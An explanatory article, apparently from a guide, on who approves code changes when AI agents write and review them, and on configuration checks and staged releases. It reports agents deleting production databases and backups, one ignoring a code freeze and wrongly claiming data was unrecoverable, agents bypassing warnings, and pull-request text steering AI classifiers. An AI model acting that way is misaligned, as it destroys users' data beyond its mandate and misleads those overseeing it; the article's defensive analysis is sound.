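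The study tested only Claude models, and its two goals were designed to conflict, so the safety scores reflect how agents traded one goal against the other, not how many coding mistakes they caught. But the invoice change carries a similar risk if separate agents review the endpoint, the storage permission and the database script. One agent should examine and run all three together. It should be explicitly responsible for who can see an invoice and have the authority to send back any part.

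## Who may approve a change

The colleague who commented on a change in review used to also give the approval that let it merge, so companies seldom had to think about review and approval separately. In 2026, GitHub and Anthropic released AI tools that can approve pull requests as well as review them, so companies now have to decide whose approval counts and for which changes. They use four kinds of rule.

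| Rule | Who decides | What the record contains | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every change | A colleague of the author, often the owner of the files | A name, a time and the version approved | The reviewer approves without reading closely, or changes pile up |
| A senior person approves AI-assisted work | A senior engineer | The same, plus a label for AI use | Authors leave out the label, or wait days for a senior engineer |
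| Approval depends on risk | A written policy, often with a model that rates each change | The rating, the rule that applied and any approvals | A dangerous change gets a low rating |
| A machine approves routine changes | An AI reviewer, within limits that an administrator sets | The AI reviewer's account and its comments | The AI reviewer misses a flaw and nobody else looks |

Companies can combine these rules, for example by letting a machine approve only the changes with the lowest risk rating.

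### When a person approves everything

AI can still do much of the reviewing under this rule. In a setup described in Anthropic's training material, the AI reports findings but does not approve or block a pull request, and a code owner (someone the team has made responsible for the changed files) must still approve it. Anthropic called approval "still a human call" when it introduced its AI reviewer.

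The record of an approval doesn't show whether the person read the code. Research on permission prompts, which a coding agent displays when it needs the user's approval to run a command, gives some reason to worry that they may not have. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, report a rate of 97.1% for Amazon's coding agent Kiro.

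Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But *Approval is not oversight* (Unless, 2026) reports that in an Anthropic trial with 1,053 paid testers, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and an automated check caught 89%. Anthropic benefits from this result, because Claude does more paid work when it doesn't have to wait for a person. Users also approve a command in a second, in the middle of another job, whereas a code reviewer can set time aside.

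### When a senior person approves AI-assisted work

A senior engineer may recognise flaws that a junior one doesn't know about, but senior engineers are scarce, so changes awaiting their approval queue up quickly.

The rule also depends on authors disclosing that they used AI. Many Linux kernel contributors didn't, even when the label had no downside for them. An author who has to wait two days for a senior engineer whenever AI helped has a reason not to mention it.

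If the extra check applies only to AI-written code from junior and mid-level staff, senior engineers' code is exempt even though it may come from the same model. Microsoft engineers rated identical code more highly when it seemed to come from a senior colleague, so senior engineers' changes may need the extra check too.

The best-known example of this rule comes from news reports about Amazon, and Amazon denies that it exists.

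### The Amazon outages

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending, was interrupted in one region. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro make changes to the system. Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, and the two accounts differ on several points.

| Point | What the newspaper's sources said | What the company said |
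|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Scope | One system that customers use to explore costs | One service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Cause | Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" | User error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) |
| Approval | The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, as they normally would | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
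| Second incident | An earlier outage involved Amazon Q Developer, an older AI tool | At first, that both incidents were user error; later, that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false" |

Amazon's two remarks about the second incident can both be true if it happened outside AWS or affected only internal systems. The Financial Times had already quoted the company as saying the incident didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service".

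Amazon didn't deny that Kiro was involved in the December interruption. It told the newspaper that Kiro's involvement was a coincidence and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. Anyone with that role could have deleted the environment. But an engineer might not have chosen to, and Amazon's statement doesn't describe what Kiro did, so the published facts don't show how much the AI was to blame.

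Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. Kiro requests authorisation by default, but the engineer already using it can grant it, so no second person has to approve the change. After the interruption, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. Requiring approval on pull requests wouldn't have helped, because Kiro reportedly acted directly on the live system.

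In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website and app had several outages within about a week. According to Amazon, the Financial Times suggested AI-written code had caused several of them, then corrected some of its claims. Amazon says the outages were unrelated, none involved AI-written code, and only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

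The same statement describes the cause of that outage as "unrelated to AI" and attributes it to a user error that Amazon's systems allowed to spread too far. That is accurate only if bad advice from an AI tool doesn't count as part of the cause. The advice at least contributed to the outage, though better safeguards could have contained the damage whether the advice came from an AI or a person.

News reports said that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would now need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, so other companies shouldn't treat the reported rule as established Amazon practice. Amazon does acknowledge using peer review for production access, and that review doesn't depend on whether a change is labeled AI-assisted. A rule for AI-assisted changes would have to specify whether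 they include commands an engineer types after reading an AI tool's advice.

### When approval depends on risk

Anthropic's Claude Code team uses a model to classify each pull request as needing approval from no one, one person or two people. Changes to some files always need a person's approval. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, says the goal is for most changes to merge with at most one human involved, who can be the author, without increasing reverts or incidents.

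From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but if merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would still have risen by a fifth. The models and the checks may also have improved during those months, so the figures don't isolate the effect of needing fewer approvals. The team also reverts only the problems it notices, so a missing ownership check could sit in the code for a year without adding to the count.

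Vercel, which hosts websites, also sorts changes by risk, and most changes to its largest codebase merge without human review. The company argues in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* that requiring a person to approve every styling tweak slows engineers down without making the code safer. Its classifier marks 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes as high risk, compared with 0.2% of styling changes and 0.4% of documentation changes. Vercel set it to err towards high ratings because a needless review does less harm than an unreviewed flaw. Engineers can report wrong ratings, and the company logs each report.

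Some of the 8% of security changes rated low may be harmless. A more serious weakness is that Vercel's classifier defaults to low when it finds no evidence of risk in the changed lines, and a missing check leaves no such evidence. The classifier might still rate the invoice endpoint as high risk, but only because the endpoint handles customers' bills.

A change can also become riskier after approval. Under Cursor's published template for an AI agent that assigns reviewers, the agent must rate the change again after an update and withdraw its approval if necessary. The agent may not approve anything that needs a code owner's review.

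Risk ratings can also weaken separation of duties. Anthropic lets teams approve their own project's security review if Claude rates the launch as low risk. That saves its security staff a lot of time, but the team that wants to launch also writes the design document that Claude assesses. If the team leaves something out, Claude's rating may not account for it.

A risk-based rule is worth having if reviewers spend the time it saves on sensitive changes. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 changes are sensitive and contain 32 of the 40 flawed changes. If a classifier sends 92% of those 32 to a person, about 29 get a human review. Reviewers asked to look for security problems would find about 16 of them if they caught 54%, as in the experiment by Braz and colleagues. Reviewers who read all 1,000 changes without that request, and caught 12% of the flaws, would find about 5. If they were asked to check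 all 1,000 for security, they would find about 22, but they would have roughly five times as many changes to read. The split between sensitive and routine changes is invented, and the benefit disappears if people spend less time reviewing.

### When a machine approves or blocks

GitHub's Copilot became able to approve pull requests in September 2026, as a public preview. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) distinguishes an assessment from an approval. Every Copilot review now assesses whether the change is ready, but this assessment has no effect on merging. Copilot can approve a change only if an administrator turns that on, and its approval then counts towards the number that the codebase requires.

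Administrators can let Copilot approve changes across a whole enterprise, one organisation or one codebase, and can limit it to certain files. Copilot's approval lapses if somebody adds new commits, as a person's would. GitHub published no figure with the announcement for the share of problems Copilot catches. It also listed no exception for changes written by Copilot's coding agent, so before turning the feature on, an administrator should find out whether Copilot could approve that agent's work.

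At OpenAI, an automated security review examines every engineer's pull request and can block the merge without human involvement, according to Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026), which summarises a report by The New Stack. OpenAI engineering lead Thibault Sottiaux argues that this lets people concentrate on earlier discussions of intent and design. The summary repeats a claim that the review models tested as "superhuman" for correctness and security, but gives no scores.

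Letting a machine block changes is safer than letting it approve them. If a blocking reviewer raises a false alarm, an engineer loses some time, and if it misses a flaw, the remaining checks still apply. When a machine's approval replaces a person's, a flaw the machine misses may get no further review. Even so, engineers will learn to look for ways around a blocker that raises many false alarms.

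Anthropic launched Claude Ship on 23 November 2026, moving from AI that only comments on code changes to AI that can approve them. It combines the existing code reviewer with two new agents in beta, PR Steward and Claude Approvals. PR Steward fixes failed checks, responds to comments and, according to Anthropic's *Claude Ship*, leaves approving and merging to the team. Claude Approvals applies a policy that the company using it writes in a file next to its code.

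Each rule in that file covers certain files or folders and sets how many people must approve a change to them and whether Claude may approve it. In the example from Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, changes to billing code need approval from two people, while changes to sample test data need approval from one person once the AI review passes. A rule can also depend on facts such as the number of changed lines, or on a classifier's output. If several rules cover a change, the strictest one applies. Claude Approvals reads the policy from the approved version of the codebase, so a pull request can't loosen the policy that governs it.

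Anthropic advises companies to start in "observe mode", where the tool posts its decisions but approves nothing. A company can compare those decisions with what its reviewers do before enforcing them. Even then, the check blocks merges only if the company makes it a required check on GitHub.

The documentation also lists ways for a change to merge without a second reader. The author can count as a required human approver, so the author alone may satisfy a policy that requires one. A policy can also require no human approvers, which lets code from a bot merge unread. A rule that lets Claude approve changes doesn't start a review, so Claude can approve an unreviewed change unless the company requires a review first.

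Counting the author as the required human reviewer makes less sense when an agent wrote the code. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) explains that the "/ship" command opens the pull request in the user's name. If the user hasn't read the code, such a policy could let the change merge without any human having read it, even though the record would contain a human name. A company can prevent this by requiring approval from someone other than the author.

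In *Claude Approvals*, the software engineer Mawer (2026) criticises a starter policy in Anthropic's setup guide that lets one person, who can be the author, approve a change once it passes the AI review. Claude Approvals always requires a person to approve changes to a short list of files, including the policy itself. The list omits the files that instruct coding agents and those that set up the automated checks. An agent's pull request could therefore loosen the instructions for future agents without a second person seeing it.

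Mawer also cites Anthropic's warning that text in a pull request can steer a classifier's answer. The proposed remedy is to let classifiers add human reviewers but never remove them. This is a good rule for code that handles money, logins or customer data, because a manipulated or mistaken classifier can then only waste a reviewer's time. It still allows machine approval, since a fixed rule can exempt a documentation folder from human review without a model's judgment.

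Amazon now lets an AI model answer some of Kiro's permission prompts. A feature introduced in November 2026, which is off by default, uses an Anthropic model to approve routine actions, block unsafe ones and ask the user about the rest. Giri and Raina report that, of the actions the model reviewed in a one-week internal sample, it handled about 97% without asking the user, sent about 2% to the user and blocked under 1%. They don't say how many of the approved actions were dangerous. The feature may be best compared with having no approval at all, because 13.4% of sessions in an earlier sample had started with the prompts switched off.

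### Should people stop approving routine changes?

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) makes the most direct case for machine approval. Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues from existing studies rather than a new experiment.

The argument begins with the four purposes of review: finding defects, enforcing a consistent style, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. Monperrus says agents can serve all four. They can trace data through a program and run its tests, correct names that break the team's conventions, and write explanations and summaries when a change merges.

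Monperrus argues that human review of AI-written code gives only an appearance of safety. Reviewers approve code that looks right and passes its tests because checking it properly takes more effort than they can spare. Agents also produce many more changes for the same number of reviewers, which makes the reviews even more rushed.

Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working time on review, and those who submit code often wait more than a day for a response. As AI reviewers catch more defects, fewer remain for people to find, but human review takes as much time as before. Monperrus concludes that an independent agent should approve routine changes, while people should approve high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

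The argument about volume is hard to dispute at companies that use agents heavily. Wang says daily merged changes in Anthropic's main codebase rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. At ten minutes each, 30,000 reviews would take 5,000 hours a day, which is a full working day for 625 people. Few other companies have this problem on that scale, but one whose agents double its output will have a smaller version of it.

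The evidence is mixed on whether human review has become a formality. Chen and Stratton studied company records and found longer reviews with more comments after firms adopted coding agents. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report that the share of merged agent pull requests on GitHub with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to nearly the human baseline of about 14% by early 2026. But they also cite a study by Yu and colleagues, which found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

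Those GitHub figures depend on who counts as a reviewer. In 40.1% of agent pull requests, only the developer who had invoked the agent examined the change, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Agents' code gets independent human review more often than human-written code if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less often if the developer counts as the author. A company that counts the author towards its approval rule also has to decide which of the two that developer is.

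Monperrus compares agents with the reviews that people do now. But even where those reviews are a formality, a company could improve them instead of removing them, for example by asking reviewers to look for security problems.

There is little evidence that agents have reached the necessary level. Monperrus relies heavily on SWE-bench, where the best agents resolve more than 80% of tasks. That benchmark measures whether an agent can fix a problem, not whether it can find flaws in someone else's code, and maintainers often reject fixes that pass its tests. In research on review itself, a 2022 system's comments matched those of trained reviewers on part of its test set, and more recent AI reviewers found about a third of the known defects in one benchmark. That may be better than a hurried person would do, and newer models may do better, but it doesn't show that a second reader is unnecessary.

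Monperrus also calls agent reviews "instantaneous, deterministic, and auditable". They do leave a detailed record, but Anthropic's review takes 20 minutes on average, and AI models can give different answers to the same question.

Monperrus accepts that shared blind spots are a further problem. The proposed remedies are to require agreement between several independent agents, to train reviewers to admit uncertainty, and to use specialised models for security. *Claude Reviewing Claude*, by the developer paddo (2026), offers some evidence for using different models. In 51 cases, a model from another company reviewed a change that Claude had already reviewed. It found a serious bug in 29 of them, including one that let a user read another user's files.

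Twelve of those 29 cases came from one large pull request, and some of the bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews. Claude also decided which findings were real. The logs don't include a second review by Claude for comparison, and it might have found some of the same bugs. So they show that one AI review isn't enough, but not how much of the improvement came from changing the model. Agreement between agents also helps less when their errors overlap. Monperrus concedes that nobody has fully solved the problem of instructions hidden in the code under review.

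Machine approval also makes accountability harder, because a machine that approves a change exposing customers' invoices can't explain itself to them or be disciplined. Monperrus replies that companies can govern an AI reviewer like any other automated check, and that they should consider ethical questions when they set requirements and after release. This works if a named person owns the policy that let the machine approve the change, and the company should name that person before it turns on automatic approval. GitHub's principle that whoever presses "Merge" is responsible for the code doesn't settle who is responsible when a bot opens the pull request, a machine approves it and it merges automatically.

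People could also lose their understanding of the code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody has a complete mental picture of its codebase. That was probably true of most large programs before AI, and a team can manage as long as someone understands each part. But if nobody reads the routine changes, there may be parts that no one understands.

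Monperrus suggests that agents can explain each change, and that pair programming and mentoring can replace the conversations that review used to prompt. The agents' explanations help only if someone reads them. Losing those review conversations also weakens Monperrus's proposal, because the people who approve the risky changes have to know how the rest of the system works. A reviewer who hasn't looked at the storage code for a year may not realise what a new permission exposes.

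### Where practitioners disagree

Agarwal and colleagues randomly sampled 3,100 articles and Reddit threads about code review from a collection of 38,709. They used AI models to label the claims in the sample, then built a map of 26 factors and 67 cause-and-effect links between them.

Practitioners mostly agree that more changes lead to tired reviewers and shallower reviews, and that polished AI code makes reviewers less suspicious. Shallow reviews leave reviewers with less understanding of the code, which makes their later reviews worse.

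The researchers marked only three links as contested. Two concern whether fully automated review makes code better and more secure. Supporters say that, with enough context, it catches real defects, particularly those that span several files. Critics say it misses the serious problems and creates false confidence. The third is whether approval policies slow changes down, a disagreement that partly reflects differences between the policies. Requiring a person to approve every change adds delay, while requiring one only for risky changes can reduce it.

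The study doesn't report what share of developers holds each view. People who write about code review tend to be enthusiasts, tool vendors or people who recently dealt with an incident, and AI may have written some of the texts. The researchers also haven't tested the claimed causal links. They suggest that a team's expertise and review process determine whether AI helps, which would explain how two developers can report opposite experiences and both be right.

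### The invoice change under a risk-based rule

A risk-based policy for the invoice company might treat the three parts of the change like this:

| Part | Why it is risky | Who must approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Web endpoint | It returns customers' records | A developer other than the requester, who confirms that one customer can't download another's invoice |
| Storage permission | It lets the web server read every invoice | The owner of the storage and a security engineer |
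| Database script | It writes to a million live records | The owner of the billing data, after a trial run on a copy |

A machine could review all three parts and block any of them, but its approval wouldn't replace a person's. If the agent later corrected a spelling mistake on the download button, the machine could approve that change without a person.

A policy based on size would fail here. The storage permission may be a single line, while the endpoint and its tests take up hundreds. If a machine could approve any change of fewer than ten lines, the permission could merge without anyone asking why the web server needs access to every invoice.

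If the agent submits the three parts as separate pull requests, each will get its own approvals, so the policy should also name one person to approve the whole feature before any of it goes live.

A change made directly in the cloud provider's control panel would bypass all of these approvals, so the company would also need to require a second person's approval for production access, as Amazon now does.

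## Configuration, data and staged release

Requiring a second person's approval for production access covers changes made by hand, but many changes to settings and data are automatic. A program generates a file and sends it to every server, and the servers load it within seconds. People may have tested and reviewed that program years ago, but nobody checks each new file.

### How settings and data get past the gates

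On 19 July 2024, a file of this kind crashed more than eight million Windows devices. The security company CrowdStrike released it at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. CrowdStrike's security program used the file to look for new attack techniques, and the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the release as part of "regular operations".

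New versions of CrowdStrike's program go through stress tests, fuzzing and Microsoft's certification. The files that the company sends out between versions faced less demanding checks because it classes them as "configuration data" and not as code (*External Technical Root Cause Analysis*, 2024). But part of the program runs in the core of Windows, so a file that makes it fail can crash the whole computer.

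The definition for one type of attack pattern listed 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed because the 21st field was set to match anything in testing and in the first few live files, so the program never tried to read the missing value. The 19 July file required a specific value in that field. The program read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike's automatic validator for these files passed this one. The validator relied on the definition, so it checked the file as if the program would supply 21 values, and it didn't run the file in the program that would read it. CrowdStrike then sent the file out without a staged release. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. About 99% of the affected program's installations were back online by 29 July.

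Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between many websites and their visitors, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. Cloudflare (2025) traces it to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. Every five minutes, a query on that database built a settings file for the software that detects bots. After the change, the query listed many entries twice. The software normally used about 60 entries and had a limit of 200. When the file exceeded that limit, the software failed instead of rejecting the file. Visitors saw error pages from 11:28. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything worked by 17:06.

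Cloudflare's engineers were making the permission change gradually, but the file built from the database went to the whole network. The gradual change also made the fault harder to diagnose, because the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part of the database, so the network kept failing and recovering. The engineers first suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which a third party hosts, happened to go down at the same time.

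Neither company attributed its outage to AI. Cloudflare's file fed a machine-learning model, but an ordinary database query had generated the file. The two cases are relevant because when an agent edits settings, its changes go through the same fast route.

Less than three weeks later, another settings change at Cloudflare disrupted 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare concluded that both outages came from its ability to change settings worldwide within seconds. Unlike settings changes, its software releases already went to employees first and then to growing shares of customers, and were reversed automatically if something went wrong.

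Cloudflare wanted that speed because its bot detection has to keep up with attackers who change tactics, and because the December change was an urgent response to a newly discovered vulnerability. If every security update waited a day at 1% of traffic, customers could be open to attack for that day. A company can reasonably release such updates faster, but even ten minutes on a few machines would have revealed that a file crashed every computer reading it.

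### Agents with access to live systems

An agent that can reach production can do damage that takes longer to repair than an outage, because it can delete data.

*AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) mentions two such cases. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, an online service for building software, deleted a company's production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The agent had write access to the live database, and the freeze was only an instruction, so no technical control prevented the deletion. The agent wrongly told the user that the data couldn't be restored, but a rollback recovered it. Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones.

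The other case was in April 2026, when an agent deleted the production database of a startup called PocketOS, along with every backup of the storage volume. It took nine seconds and a single request to the hosting service, which ran without waiting for a person to confirm it. Because the agent's access included the backups, any recovery depended on copies outside that access.

Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses, wrote about what happened there. In early 2026, he was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports that he wanted the two sites to share infrastructure, although Claude advised against it.

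Both sites used Terraform, a tool that builds servers, networks and databases from a written description. Terraform compares its record of what it has built with that description to determine what to create, change or delete. A setup mistake on Grigorev's new laptop caused the automation to misidentify which resources were real and which were duplicates, according to Fortune (2026). Grigorev's account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, says the agent then ran a Terraform command that deleted the course platform's production infrastructure.

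The lost database held two and a half years of records. The command also deleted the snapshots that Grigorev had counted on as backups, because they belonged to the same setup. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data within about a day.

Terraform guards against this situation by using one command to preview changes and another to carry them out. A passage quoted in the forum thread *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS*, posted by dsr12 (2026), shows that Grigorev had let the agent run both without reviewing the preview himself. One commenter objected that the two steps exist so that somebody can confirm the plan before it runs. The commenter is right, and the agent proposing a change shouldn't be the only one to read the preview. The same applies to an AI reviewer that approves its own product's code.

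Grigorev teaches Terraform, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the mistake. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he takes responsibility for it instead of blaming the AI, and argues that limiting access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command. The three cases support this. There are many ways to delete a database, and a list of forbidden commands has to include all of them, but an agent without the right credentials can't use any.

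### Checks for settings and data

A company can't always keep agents away from production, because an agent may have the job of applying approved changes. Five checks can limit the damage, though the incidents above show that each can fail.

A preview of an infrastructure change lists everything the tool will create, alter or delete. For the invoice company's database script, a preview could count the records the script will change and show old and new values for a sample of them. A person can overlook one deletion in a list of 200 harmless changes, so a program should also check the list and stop any plan that deletes a database. The preview also relies on the tool's record of what exists, which can be wrong, as it was on Grigorev's laptop.

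**Validating data against rules.** Before the new column goes live, a program can check that each of its million values points to a file that exists, that no value is blank, and that the file belongs to the same customer as the invoice. The last rule would catch a script that filled in the wrong owners, an error that even a formal proof of the endpoint would miss. At Cloudflare, enforcing a limit of 200 entries before the file went out would have been enough. Cloudflare has since decided to check files from its own systems as strictly as it checks input from users. In effect, it added a trust boundary, since its software had accepted the file as safe merely because Cloudflare had produced it.

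A validator also needs an accurate definition of what the program supplies. The definition used by CrowdStrike's validator didn't match, so the company corrected the program, added a check to it, and now tests every new file before release.

A company must also decide what happens when validation fails. Cloudflare's systems now keep using the last good settings when possible. For cases where that isn't possible, engineers have decided in advance whether each system should continue with reduced functions or stop. Continuing makes sense for bot detection, because stopping would cause an outage. But if the settings that control who may see an invoice are unreadable, the endpoint should refuse every request, because blocking downloads for an hour does less harm than letting strangers download invoices for that long.

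**Protecting against deletion.** Many cloud services let an owner mark a database so that it can't be deleted until someone removes the mark. This protection is weak if the agent can remove the mark itself, so the right to remove it should belong to a separate account that the agent can't use. Warnings are even weaker, because when one blocks an automated command, the error message often includes the option that skips it, according to Prisma, which makes database tools. An agent trying to finish its task may then use that option. Prisma cites a case in which a request to add one field to a database ended with 87 deleted tables, because the project's settings pointed at production and the tool didn't check.

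Running the invoice script on a recent copy of the database shows how long it takes, how many records it changes and whether it stops halfway. A database of made-up invoices protects customers' privacy better but is less useful, because it won't contain oddities such as an invoice from 2011 with no customer number. Either test can also miss faults that appear only on production hardware or under production traffic.

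**Keeping backups beyond the agent's reach.** A backup protects against an agent's deletions only if the credential that can delete the data can't also delete the backup. The simplest arrangement is a separate cloud account that accepts new copies and doesn't let anyone delete recent ones. PocketOS's volume backups and Grigorev's snapshots could both be deleted with the same credential as the data. The company also has to practise restoring backups, because an untested copy may be incomplete. Even with a good nightly backup, it can lose up to a day of invoices.

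The flaw rates that Veracode and Kraishan measured for AI-written code shouldn't be used to estimate how often these checks will be needed, because neither measured infrastructure definitions. A mistake there is less likely to be a classic vulnerability and more likely to be a wrong name, permission or size. A firm can measure its own rate by having an agent write a few dozen infrastructure changes for a test account and comparing each preview with the request.

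### How a staged release works

A staged release accepts that some faults will get past every earlier check. It usually has four steps:

1. The company sends the change to a small share of users or machines, often starting with its own staff.
2. It compares that group with everyone else on measures such as errors, crashes and response times, for long enough to collect useful data.
3. If the two groups look alike, it widens the release, for example to 10%, then 50%, then everyone, and compares them again each time.
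4. If they differ, it rolls the change back, ideally without waiting for a person.

CrowdStrike adopted this method for its files after the outage, with a waiting period at each stage. If the first stage had contained 1% of the devices that crashed, about 80,000 would have gone down instead of eight million. That would still be a serious outage, so the first group should be much smaller than 1% for a company of that size.

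Cloudflare (2026) reports that it now also releases most of its internal settings changes gradually, through a system called Snapstone that monitors for problems and reverses changes automatically. One of its services sends updates to customers on the free plan first, so they encounter faults before other customers do. This is a sensible commercial choice, but customers on the free plan might want to know about it.

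Cloudflare says this work would have prevented both outages. That is believable, because both faults immediately caused obvious failures. Staged release is much less effective against rare faults.

Suppose a hypothetical service handles 10 million requests a day, and a new fault affects one request in 100,000. If the first stage of the release gets 1% of traffic for an hour, it covers about 4,200 requests. The chance that at least one of them fails is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^4,167, or about 4%, so the first stage will show no failures from the fault about 96% of the time.

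| Stage | Requests | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of traffic for an hour | 4,167 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 10% for an hour | 41,667 | 0.4 | 34% |
| 1% for a day | 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10% for a day | 1,000,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| Full release for a day | 10,000,000 | 100 | Practically certain |

A day at 10% is sufficient in the table only if somebody recognises the failures as new. If one request in 10,000 already fails for other reasons, a day at 10% of traffic produces about 1,000,000/10,000 = 100 ordinary errors, and the fault adds 10. The ordinary count varies by about 10 from day to day by chance (the square root of 100), so 110 errors wouldn't stand out. At full release, when all users are exposed to the fault, it adds 100 errors to about 1,000, which normally vary by about 32, so an attentive team would probably notice.

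A team can detect problems more easily by separating errors by type. Ten failures with a message that has never appeared before are easy to spot, even among 100 familiar ones. Longer stages also help, but if agents produce dozens of changes a day, each stage will contain many changes, and a rise in errors won't show which one caused it.

The missing ownership check would go unnoticed at every stage. When a customer downloads a stranger's invoice, the server records a successful request, so the group with the flaw looks as healthy as the group without it. The company would need a more specific measure, such as the number of downloads by customers who don't own the invoice, but anyone who thought of measuring that would probably have added the check to the endpoint.

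Staging also has to suit the kind of change. The database script can fill in 10,000 records, pause for validation and then continue, which limits how many values a mistake can overwrite. It should save the old values first so that the team can restore them. The storage permission is harder to stage, because the web server either can read the invoices or can't. The company could put a few test invoices in a separate storage area and grant access to that first.

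### A fault that waited three months

Microsoft's email service failed on 12 November 2026 because of a fault that a staged release would have been unlikely to reveal. Within about an hour, people had reported problems in 74 countries and territories, according to Spiker's *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (2026). The disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC that Thursday to 16:10 on Friday, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

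The fault came from a Windows update that Microsoft made in July for its gateway servers, which pass users' connections on to email and other services. Under heavy load, parts of a Windows process got stuck waiting for one another until the server ran out of processing power and memory (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). The problem is worse on machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft's load tests had focused on weaker machines with fewer, so the update passed. It then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

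Microsoft's final report (2026) lists three conditions that coincided in November: planned maintenance that had reduced capacity, a shift of traffic from Teams (its chat and meeting service) to the same gateways, and the North American peak. Microsoft says the servers could normally have coped with this combination. The final report corrects the preliminary one, which had put the lost capacity at nearly 14% and blamed an unrelated fault.

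When the first servers froze, the system moved their users to healthy ones, which then froze too. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers had stopped responding. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) adds that the barriers meant to keep a failure in one region from reaching others didn't hold. Waiting traffic also overwhelmed each server as soon as engineers restarted it.

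Unlike in the one-in-100,000 example, a longer or larger first stage wouldn't have helped, because even three months of release to every customer hadn't revealed the fault. A staged release shows how a change behaves under the conditions that occur during the release, and the combination that triggered this fault came later. A load test on the newest servers had a better chance of finding it.

The fault was also harder to remove because the change behind it was months old. Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna said the usual tools for reversing a change couldn't quickly undo one from that long ago. By November, many later changes may have depended on the July version. Engineers instead wrote a new update that restored the earlier behaviour of the affected part of Windows, and began installing it at 07:20 UTC on Friday, about 15 hours after the trouble started.

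Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* reports that Microsoft says AI didn't cause the outage. But heavy use of coding agents would make a dormant fault like this one harder to trace. At 30,000 merged changes a day, roughly the rate Anthropic reached in September, three million more changes would follow the faulty one in 100 days. A company can prepare by giving risky changes an off switch, keeping it in place for months after release, and occasionally testing that it still works.

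Microsoft plans to use more AI in responding to future outages. *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage* (Landymore, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the company wants to resolve global incidents within an hour, partly by having agents help engineers diagnose them. Engineers had exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats while the data they needed was scattered across several systems. An agent is well suited to searching that data and needs only read permission to do it. An agent that could also apply its proposed repair would need every check described above, and people are most tempted to skip those checks during an outage.

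### Does AI-written code cause more outages?

Woodruff concedes that nobody can show that AI-written code caused any of the November 2026 outages. Amazon denies that AI-written code caused its outages in March. The deletions at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS are clearer cases, but in both, an agent acted directly on a live system, which is a different danger from code that passes review and fails later.

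Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders in July and August 2026, all at large American and British companies that build critical software on complex codebases. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of them said their organisation had experienced a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Respondents also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before engineers fully understand it.

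A figure as high as 81% could appear even if AI code were exactly as reliable as human code. Suppose AI writes 40% of a company's code, and the company has three incidents in six months, each caused by a random piece of code. The chance that at least one involves AI-written code is 1 − 0.6^3, or 78%. Large companies often have more than three incidents, which would raise the chance further. To compare the risks, the survey would also have had to ask how many incidents involved human-written code.

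The answers also depend on how each leader interpreted "linked to". A leader might count an outage because AI wrote the faulty line, because an engineer followed bad advice from a chatbot, or because the team uses AI for all its work. Leaders may not know which of these happened, particularly if their engineers were the ones who found the cause. Undo also gains customers if companies worry about debugging AI code.

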